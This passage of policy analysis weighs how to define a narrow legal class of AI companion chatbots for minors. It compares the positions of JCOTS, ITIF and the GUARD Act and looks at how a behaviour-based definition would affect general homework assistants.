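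The case for a narrow class with strict duties is strongest for products that offer children little except a simulated relationship. JCOTS rejects a separate legal category but reports that companion chatbots carry heightened risks. It cites a study of more than 400 companion apps that found they collected extensive personal data, let users base characters on real people, and did not restrict intimate images made without consent. Keeping minors off such apps would do little harm to their schoolwork, and a regulator could concentrate on a few hundred products instead of every chatbot on the market.

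In its report, ITIF supports defining a narrow class of products but opposes barring minors from AI companions, because it thinks safe ones can support young people when nobody else is available. The GUARD Act defines a narrow class, bars minors from it, and sets lighter rules for other chatbots.

A strict duty gives companies a strong reason to get their products out of the class. The homework helper's maker will simply rewrite its advertisements if the definition depends on marketing, but if it depends on behaviour, the maker will have to drop the older student and the questions about feelings, which is what the legislature wants. The class also has to stay narrow when a court interprets it. If a court read the GUARD Act's clause on emotional disclosures to cover the general assistant, a ban meant for artificial friends would also take away the assistant that 5 million minors can use for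 homework.
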